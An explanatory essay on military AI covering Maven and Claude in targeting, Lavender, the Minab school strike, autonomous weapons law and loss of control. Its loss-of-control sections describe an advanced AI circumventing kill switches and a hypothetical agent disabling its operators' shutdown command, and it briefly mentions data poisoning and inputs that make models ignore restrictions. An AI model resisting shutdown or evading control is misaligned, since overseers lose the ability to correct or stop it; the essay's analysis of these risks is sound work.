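# Three objections to military AI: unreliable decision support, autonomous weapons and loss of control

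## The three objections and the systems they concern

Military artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that plans supplies and maintenance to weapons that find and strike targets on their own. Armed forces adopt it largely for speed and to process more surveillance data than their analysts could read. Critics object on three grounds, which people often confuse in public debate. Some say the software makes too many mistakes and that its users trust it too readily. Others hold that machines should not choose whom to attack, however well they do it. A third group fears that highly capable AI systems could act against their operators' intentions and resist correction.

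The unreliability objection is that military AI is wrong too often, and people trust it too much, for it to be used in decisions about force. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy think tank, takes this view. After American media reported that US forces had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in operations against the leaders of Venezuela and Iran, she questioned whether such models could succeed "in any military settings at all because of how flawed they are" (Euronews, *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare*, 2026). Her objection applies even if a person approves every strike, when the approval rests on bad output that nobody tests.

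The autonomy objection is that machines should not select and attack targets, or certain targets, without human judgement. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Some of the worry is also about error, because the effects of such weapons are hard to predict. But an opponent could accept that a particular weapon rarely misses and still want it banned.

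The loss-of-control objection is that capable AI systems may pursue aims their operators did not intend and cannot correct. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy on objectives that operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the military version of the argument, which is that ordinary weapons have kill switches or human overseers, but a sufficiently advanced artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with a broad, human-like range of abilities) might recognise any such control as an obstacle to its objectives and find a way round it.

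These arguments developed among different groups. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes AI safety researchers and military AI ethicists as two camps, and criticizes the safety researchers for mostly describing the danger of losing control in vague and abstract terms. When the debates overlap, people easily apply arguments against one kind of system to another. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that such criticisms do not always transfer, and they want writers to name the system they mean instead of saying "AI" wherever they can. That may be asking a lot, but the warning is sound. For example, evidence that a targeting program misidentifies people is little help in judging whether a language model would resist being shut down.

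### Where the systems sit in targeting

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack and then attack it. National doctrines divide it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several doctrines into four phases:

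1. Commanders set the overall goals.
2. Staff develop targets: they identify people or objects to strike, draw up lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission, finding the target and attacking it.
4. Staff assess what the attack achieved.

In practice the phases overlap and influence one another. Force is applied in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have begun much earlier.

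A decision-support system is software that filters information, nominates targets or recommends actions to a person who then decides. Armed forces had such tools long before machine learning. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula, so the same inputs always return the same answer. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output.

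Nadibaidze and her co-authors sort the AI-based systems by what they do. Descriptive systems collect and organise existing data. Predictive systems estimate what is likely. For example, the US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly scored people in Pakistan based on their phone records and movements to pick out possible couriers for terrorist groups. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, such as which weapon to use. A single product may do all three.

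Decision support systems can in principle be used in every phase of targeting, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. In the second phase, systems reportedly already nominate and rank targets, for instance by flagging a person whose daily habits resemble those of other suspects. During a mission, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. After an attack, software can help estimate the damage. Some commentators also see a benefit for civilians, because better maps of critical infrastructure could improve estimates of collateral damage before an attack.

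Autonomous weapons belong only to the third phase. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, by matching what its sensors detect against a target profile that people programmed in advance. People decide what type of thing counts as a target, and the weapon applies that description to a particular object, at a time and place its user may not know. Such weapons do not require AI, and some definitions include landmines. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator picks the target and fires.

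Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons, which execute targeting decisions, from decision-support systems, which help people make them. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can therefore kill directly, while one by a decision-support system can kill only if a person acts on it. Militaries want autonomous weapons to extend their reach and endurance, including in areas where an enemy has cut communications. They want decision support to spare analysts from going through intelligence by hand and to help them decide faster.

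### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe an operator's control over a weapon in terms of a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the system cannot fire until that person authorises it. A person on the loop supervises a system that will fire by itself unless the person stops it. A person is out of the loop if they cannot intervene after activation, as when a drone loses its radio link and continues its attack under its own guidance.

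These are ways of using a machine, and the same machine may allow more than one. The standard example is Patriot, an air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its launchers fire interceptors at those the system classifies as threats. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which Blanchard and Bruun call manual, the computer helps to identify and rank threats, but an operator must authorise the engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator halts it. By the definitions above, Patriot is a decision-support system in semi-automatic mode and an autonomous weapon in automatic mode.

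The labels can shift even more than that suggests. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists a separate setting for identification, which determines whether an operator or the computer decides if a radar track is friendly, unknown or hostile. An operator may therefore manually authorise a shot at an aircraft that only the computer has identified as hostile.

A single order can change Patriot from a system that needs human approval to fire into one that fires unless a human stops it, as an incident during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows. Patriot had already shot down a British Tornado jet, and commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire without a human order. The computer then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist,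 a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, this order let it fire unless someone intervened, and it launched an interceptor. The interceptor searched for a missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

Accounts of the 2003 cases are hard to reconcile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of them Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and that a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down, and Hawley says the same of the F-18. If specialists cannot agree afterwards which mode a weapon was in, a rule that covers only one mode may be hard to enforce. Blanchard and Bruun draw the milder conclusion that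 a system's configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine its function as much as its design does.

### General-purpose models in military software

Both categories are older than general-purpose models, which are large AI models, such as large language models, trained for many tasks rather than one military function. Armed forces began using these models for targeting through software they already had. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to identify objects in drone video, of which it had more than four million hours by 2019. This was image recognition, a comparatively narrow task. Google took part at first but did not renew the contract after its employees protested in 2018. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the data-analysis company Palantir is among the firms that have since worked on the platform.

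By early 2026 Palantir's Maven Smart System also contained Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays press reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven reportedly also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The reports attribute these functions to Maven as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the work came from Claude and how much from older components.

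Claude was then the only large AI model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. That changed after a contract dispute in which Anthropic insisted on terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded software for "all lawful purposes". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September. Maven had switched months earlier, and its users had by then tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for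 generative AI.

Maven has meanwhile replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A platform with so many functions is difficult to place in any one category of decision support. The change of supplier also makes its reliability harder to judge, because results obtained with one model inside Maven may not hold for the next.

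All three objections also apply to a single product, the general-purpose model. Khlaaf objects to the errors that language models make. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about autonomous weapons. The fear of losing control concerns what more capable general-purpose systems might do if armed forces gave them wider powers.

### Terms for what can go wrong

A system is reliable if it functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. Software that recognises tanks well in open desert may therefore be unreliable in a wooded valley. A false positive occurs when a system reports a threat where there is none, as Patriot did when it tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist.

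Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Patriot is an early parallel, although engineers wrote its rules instead of using machine learning. Its automatic mode reused firing logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, in lower, more crowded airspace where mistaken identification was much more likely. Hawley calls the result "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

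Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can lead people to do nothing because the machine gave no alert, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. For example, a Patriot operator might confirm a shot at a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile, despite signs to the contrary.

Misalignment is a difference between the aims an AI system acts on and those its developers or operators intended. Suppose commanders tell an AI agent to keep an air-defence network running, and it disables their shutdown command because a shutdown would interrupt the network. This differs from ordinary unreliability because the agent competently pursued the wrong aim, though an investigator might struggle to tell which had occurred from a single bad outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that misalignment and loss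 of control, which writers often treat as nearly the same thing, can occur separately, since people may lose control through disruption that AI causes without any AI system gaining control itself.

The table sets out each objection in its usual form.

| Objection | System objected to | How harm arises | Who or what is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Decision-support systems, including those that use general-purpose models | The software gives a false or misleading output, and a person acts on it without a real check | The faulty software, the officials who fielded it and the users who trusted it too far |
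| Autonomy | Autonomous weapons, especially those that target people | The weapon attacks a person or object that no human judged to be a target on that occasion | The states and commanders who left the choice to a machine |
| Loss of control | Highly capable general-purpose models with military powers | The system pursues an aim that nobody intended, and its operators cannot correct or stop it | The system's misaligned aims, and the developers and commanders who gave it power without a dependable means of control |

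## Unreliable decision support

Engineers have to show that an airliner or a nuclear plant is reliable enough for its job before it goes into service, because people may die if it fails. Khlaaf trained in this discipline, safety engineering, and wants armed forces to hold targeting software to the same rule. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes how such an assessment works. The developer makes a specific claim that could turn out to be false, and assessors test the system against it. For example, they can test a claim that the software tells tanks from lorries 95% of the time, in snow and with a given camera, but not a claim that it will improve commanders' awareness, because no test could refute that.

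The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software. Khlaaf therefore has to argue only that nobody has shown a program to be fit for choosing targets, not that it has killed the wrong people. In the PBS interview *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she says that the military used to verify new equipment independently and that AI companies are now "grading their own homework". Armed forces may have secret test results, but these cannot settle a public dispute.

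Having a person approve each target does not reassure her either. She considers the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "superficial in practice" because of automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments on human reviewers. She argues that a model too unreliable to fire a weapon by itself is also too unreliable to recommend targets.

### What the accuracy figures measured

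Khlaaf told PBS that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations and about 50% on average, which she compared to flipping a coin. In a later interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she put the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60%.

The range matches tests of Maven's image recognition that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Khlaaf named no test for the 50% figure, which may be a rough average of the other two.

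These tests measured whether software recognised objects in images, not whether a recognised object was a lawful target or how well analysts did when they used Maven's output alongside their own judgement. The summary figures also do not separate objects that Maven missed from objects that it wrongly reported. If Maven overlooked many tanks but seldom mistook a tractor for one, it would be of little help to soldiers but would not be especially dangerous to farmers. The comparison with a coin toss is also weak, because a program that has to name one of many kinds of object would be right far less than half the time by guessing.

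The tests also predate the Iran war. They measured image recognition, and Maven has changed a good deal since then, so they don't show how accurate its targeting was in 2026. Under the rule of safety engineering, though, this lack of evidence counts against the software.

Khlaaf's other example is an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. She says the Air Force thought the program was 90% accurate but found that it was only 25% accurate in practice. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the 90% was the program's estimate of its own success, and the 25% came from a test under changed conditions, not from combat. The case is therefore a good example of distribution shift, but it doesn't show how often fielded software is wrong.

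### How errors arise

HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that developers had trained the Air Force program to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle, but testers tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. A person who knows what a missile looks like would probably recognize one from overhead, but the program had learned patterns that depended on the oblique angle. In war, weather, smoke, rubble and camouflage constantly change how things look. Maven was reportedly trained mostly on images of deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

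Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test in 2021, was troubled more by the program's confidence than by its low score. "It was confidently wrong," he said. If software reports 90% confidence in a target, a busy analyst has little reason to check the target again, and the figure doesn't show that conditions have changed.

Software can also work as designed and still give a false result because its data are wrong. In the simplest case, nobody has corrected an old record. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who initially led Project Maven, told the Washington Post that supplying current and accurate data was the biggest challenge.

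Enemies can corrupt data on purpose, and did so long before machine learning. In the late 1960s the United States scattered some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and computers in Thailand used their signals to predict where supply convoys would be. The system could detect vibrations but could not tell a truck from an ox cart. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay on the history of targeting, recounts how the North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines and herded animals past the sensors.

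General-purpose models give an enemy more ways to attack. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can plant material to corrupt a model, a tactic called data poisoning. Khlaaf told PBS that, according to Anthropic, about 250 altered documents are enough to change a model's behaviour. An attacker would still have to make the change useful inside a system he cannot see, which may be much harder than planting the documents. Khlaaf and colleagues add that people paid to label data or rate a model's answers could sabotage it, and that carefully written inputs can make a finished model ignore its restrictions.

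Language models can also fabricate fluent answers that have no basis in the material they received, and the wording may not reveal this. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools had to plan how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. They produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* notes that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Someone therefore has to check each plan, which takes up some of the time saved.

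Errors can then pass from one program to the next, which is the subject of the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), a visual project made with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. A "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from detecting something to destroying it. Khlaaf says militaries now link several kinds of algorithm along this chain, each with its own flaws, so that one program's output becomes the next one's input.

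Small error rates add up when a decision-support system works in several stages. Suppose it has six, such as spotting a vehicle, translating a phone call and matching the caller to a name. If each stage is right 95% of the time, and an error at one stage doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the chance that all six are right is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. Roughly one case in four contains at least one mistake.

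In practice, errors are seldom independent, because a false record that feeds several stages tends to make them wrong together. More than 74% of cases may then be free of error, but the errors will be harder to spot because the stages seem to confirm each other. This also happens without AI. In 1999 the CIA tried to locate a Yugoslav military supply office from a street address and outdated maps, and the resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Artificial Bureaucracy's essay cites Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer who studied the case. He found that each review of the target had relied on the one before, so a single error looked as though several people had checked it.

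### Separating military and commercial models

Khlaaf and colleagues propose that the danger of poisoned data may make it necessary to separate military AI from commercial models altogether. Their main reason is that military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a complete record of everything that went into building them. Commercial developers cannot provide this record for a model trained on much of the web and adjusted by large numbers of workers, so a buyer cannot rule out tampering during development.

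Their other reason for keeping commercial models out of military systems is personal data. These models are trained on information about ordinary people, which could also help an armed force find or watch them. Attackers can sometimes recover training data just by querying a model, even if its developer keeps the model secret. The proposal would therefore also keep personal data out of commercial models.

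*Mind the Gap* asks governments to assess whether they can build military models without commercial sources at all, and whether such models would be more accurate. It concedes that even a purely military model would still make errors and could leak data to people who observed its output.

Khlaaf says that models built for one military task are more accurate than general commercial ones. This may be true, but the worst accuracy figures she gives are for image-recognition software built for military use. Separating military models from commercial ones would make sabotage harder and investigation easier, but it would not by itself enable a program to recognise a missile from a new angle. The Pentagon still uses commercial models, having replaced Claude with those of other suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic.

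### A screening example

The harm a given error rate causes depends on how rare real targets are. In a hypothetical example, an army screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 are combatants. Its software correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. A human reviewer then checks each flag and removes half of the false ones and 5% of the true ones.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
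|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Left after human review | 171 | 245 | 416 |

The software classifies almost 95% of the 10,000 people correctly, but only 180 of the 670 people it flags (27%) are correctly identified. It flags 90% of the people it is looking for and only 5% of civilians, but civilians are so much more numerous that they make up most of the flags. The reviewer removes 245 civilians from the list, but another 245 remain and make up 59% of it.

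A reviewer who catches half of the errors is therefore not enough here. For nine in ten flags to be right before review, the software could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 civilians, or about 0.2%, which is a much lower error rate than "95% accurate" suggests.

Defenders of such software can fairly reply that armed forces do not have to screen whole populations. Suppose other intelligence has already narrowed the 10,000 to 400 people, consisting of the 200 combatants and 200 civilians. The same program would then flag 180 combatants and 10 civilians, so about 95% of its flags would be right. It might therefore be tolerable as a further check on existing suspects but useless for searching a whole city. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without some idea of whom the army is screening.

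### Lavender and a mistranslated intercept

Lavender, an Israeli military system, is the best-known case of reported mass screening. In 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants early in the war. His sources were Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

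Abraham's sources said that the army had checked by hand several hundred of the people Lavender flagged and found that about 10% did not belong to Hamas. In the invented example, 73% of the people flagged were flagged wrongly, so if the army's figure is right, Lavender was far more selective than that software. But 10% of 37,000 is still 3,700 people, and a 20-second check would probably have found few of them.

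The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to test either account. The 10% figure also depends on whom the army counted as Hamas members, and it does not measure how many people died because they were wrongly flagged. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Abraham's report as an earlier example of reliance on error-prone predictions, but note that Lavender is not a general-purpose model.

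In early 2025, the Associated Press investigated Israel's use of American commercial models. Khlaaf called its findings the first confirmation that armed forces were using such models directly in warfare (AI Now Institute, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, 2025). She later described on Democracy Now! a case from the investigation in which a language model translating intercepted Arabic messages rendered a word for "payment" as "payload". She said the error put people on a target list before someone caught it.

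This case shows that a single mistranslated word could endanger someone, but also that a human check can catch such an error. Khlaaf does not claim that anyone died as a result. She worries about the mistranslations that nobody catches under pressure, and we cannot estimate from one known case how many there are.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. Later reports, based on information from American officials, put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

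The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but by 2016 a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrances. The New York Times (2026) reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target, and that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, drew up the strike coordinates from the agency's old data.

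The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, using a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the record.

Reports differ on whether AI played a part. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, rather than new technology, had probably caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view, citing its own sources. A former senior defence official made a similar point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries the Washington Post's report. The official said that the United States had been planning for a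 war with Iran for decades, and that it would have been surprising if the building had not already been on a list.

Bloomberg's later investigation, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, attributes a larger role to AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for data quality or for detecting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

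Both accounts can be true. The false record was a human failure that predated Maven's use in this war, but staff may have left it uncorrected because they assumed the software would have warned them, which would be automation bias. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. It is also not public whether Maven ranked or recommended this building.

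AI was one of several problems. The order for an overwhelming first attack left staff little time, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's findings, adds that Maven helped reduce hours of work on target lists to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near proposed targets, and none of their members reviewed the site. With more time and its earlier staff, the military might have caught the mistake whether or not it used AI.

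The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that, by mid-October 2026, the inquiry had been almost complete for months, but senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November US elections at the earliest. The claims about over-reliance on AI therefore rest on anonymous officials. Khlaaf expects such doubts to persist. She told PBS that Central Command had admitted it did not know whether AI had recommended some strikes in Iraq in 2024, though software that records this would be easy to build.

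### Human error and what AI might improve

US forces have often attacked the wrong people without using AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified the targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. Artificial Bureaucracy's essay reports that none killed its intended target, even though the bombs were precise.

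A high error rate does not by itself prove that an army should stop using the software if the analysts who would replace it also make mistakes. The software would have to perform worse than the army would without it, or make its users perform worse. The published comparisons do not settle whether it does. In the Maven tests, people recognised objects with 84% accuracy, compared with 60% for the software. In DASH-2, the software was about 400 times faster. Neither test measured how many civilians a team would have endangered with and without the software, which is the comparison both sides need.

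AI could well help prevent failures like the one at Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for a person to examine. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. This use is promising because a false alarm would usually waste some of an analyst's time, while a correct one might prevent a strike on a school. But the anonymous account doesn't establish what share of bad targets the function catches, and people who know that the check exists may look less carefully themselves.

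Some Air Force officials prefer to keep AI to narrow tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes one of them, Cropsey, who argues that operators can second-guess a system if they have a good idea of what its results should look like. This answers part of Khlaaf's objection because it suggests a limit on where armed forces should use software. It does little to address concerns about a platform that combines many data sources and suggests hundreds of targets.

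Faster targeting may cancel out any gain in accuracy. GZERO Media (2026) reports an estimate by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Not every processed target is struck, but if an army did strike five times as many targets and made half as many mistakes per target, it would make two and a half times as many mistakes in total. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the extra strikes shorten the war.

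Working faster also leaves people less time to question their decisions. The Army's aim by 2024 was for 20 people using Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which gives each person 72 seconds per decision. Artificial Bureaucracy's essay contrasts this with Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some of the shifts there and worked more slowly than their American colleagues because they kept reassessing the risks. Fyfe recorded no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on their shifts. They also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from taking more time.

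## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects its own target after launch, so its user cannot reject the target, whereas even an analyst who has only 72 seconds to approve a target can.

Some arguments against autonomous weapons are about poor performance, so better machines could in principle resolve them. Others would apply even to a perfect machine. Campaigners often use both kinds together, which makes it hard to know what would change their minds.

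Most autonomous weapons now in service attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, usually under a supervisor who can intervene, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC, which promotes the law of war and helps people affected by armed conflict, fears that armed forces are loosening these limits, for instance by developing swarms and weapons that circle an area in search of targets.

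### Foreseeing whom the weapon will strike

Unlike a rifleman, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the moment of attack, but has the same legal duty to attack only lawful targets. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether each strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area where it operates and for as long as it is active.

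How hard it is to predict what an autonomous weapon will attack depends on the mission. Suppose a commander releases a weapon over a town for ten hours to attack lorries carrying enemy troops. He has to be satisfied beforehand that no lorry full of fleeing civilians will match the target profile, and he can hardly know that. If the weapon instead spends ten minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for the sonar signature of a military submarine, he can be fairly confident about what it will attack. The argument therefore supports limits on targets, places and times better than it supports a general ban.

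It supports a ban only on weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee under any such limits. The ICRC's main example is a weapon that uses machine learning and changes how it works after launch. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing", which the law already forbids. It also suspects that drones in a swarm may together do things that no commander could reasonably anticipate.

A defender could reply that users can predict a weapon's behaviour without understanding it. If thousands of realistic tests show that a weapon attacks tanks and nothing else, a commander may reasonably rely on it, even if nobody can explain how its software recognises a tank. The ICRC wants users to be able to explain the weapon's effects as well as predict them, because test results may not hold in new conditions. The Air Force program that failed when given overhead images of missiles supports that caution.

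### Distinction and proportionality

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly take part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded or sick to fight.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks these judgements are too complicated to reduce to a program. His paper *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) sets out three tests the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses to decide whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause a certain degree of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. Intention is the hardest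 for a machine to detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record much the same thing whatever his motive, but he remains protected if he means to sell the weapons and becomes a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy.

Surrender is also ambiguous. Some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier who lowers his rifle may be giving up or getting ready to fire. Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, are easier to identify. A hotel becomes a military objective only under certain conditions, such as when troops are staying there, and its outline does not change when they leave.

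The separate rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A weapon could correctly identify a tank beside a crowded clinic, but firing at it could still violate this rule. The military advantage of an attack also changes during a war. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning enemy troops are due to cross it, but hardly at all the next day.

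Some legal experts suggest that commanders could judge proportionality before launch and leave other tasks to the weapon. This is plausible for a short mission over ground the commander knows well. But in a city, people move around, so the judgement may be wrong within half an hour.

### Arkin's reply

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. As Asaro describes the proposal, programmers would turn the law of war and the mission's orders into constraints, and an "ethical governor" in the weapon's software would block any action they prohibited. A robot could also sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to.

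Some critics of autonomous weapons accept that they could have advantages over human soldiers. In a 2013 report for the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend work on such weapons. But he conceded that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge and that they do not rape. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unknown figure immediately, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Heyns noted that armies might even have a duty to use these machines if they proved better at sparing civilians.

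Arkin is right to compare the machine with real soldiers, because soldiers make terrible mistakes and some commit crimes. But an ethical governor can block only what the software classifies as forbidden. If the weapon's sensors cannot distinguish a surrendering soldier from an attacking one, a rule against shooting people who surrender will not help. The governor was also a proposal, so it is not evidence of how a weapon would behave in battle.

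Asaro objects that the rules of war, unlike those of chess, need interpretation every time someone applies them. He wrote in 2012, when software could do very little of this, and his doubts about what is technically possible may become outdated. Another objection is that a robot would not panic, but it would also lack the reluctance that helps restrain soldiers. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that autonomous killing could dehumanise the people who order it as well as its targets, because official authorisation and routine wear down their moral restraint.

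Whether an autonomous weapon can comply with the law depends largely on its task. Heyns thought a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to distinguish a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian holding a large piece of metal might not. Arkin's reply therefore answers well the claim that no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, but it gives little support to using one in a crowded street.

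### The responsibility gap

The responsibility gap is the problem that there may be nobody to fairly blame when an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but it has not misidentified the soldiers or misunderstood its orders. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

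Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could not predict or control. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose whom it killed. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to bear full responsibility.

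He thinks this matters because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He also thinks that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin. If an army decided to blame the commander, it would risk punishing him for something he could not control.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that the idea is incoherent, because any machine that made genuine decisions would be responsible for them. If so, today's weapons presumably make no genuine decisions, and the blame stays with people. Sparrow's comparison with children fairly answers the general claim, since children make decisions for which we don't hold them fully responsible. But he accepts that the weapons of his day did not act independently in this sense, and likens them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire takes the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

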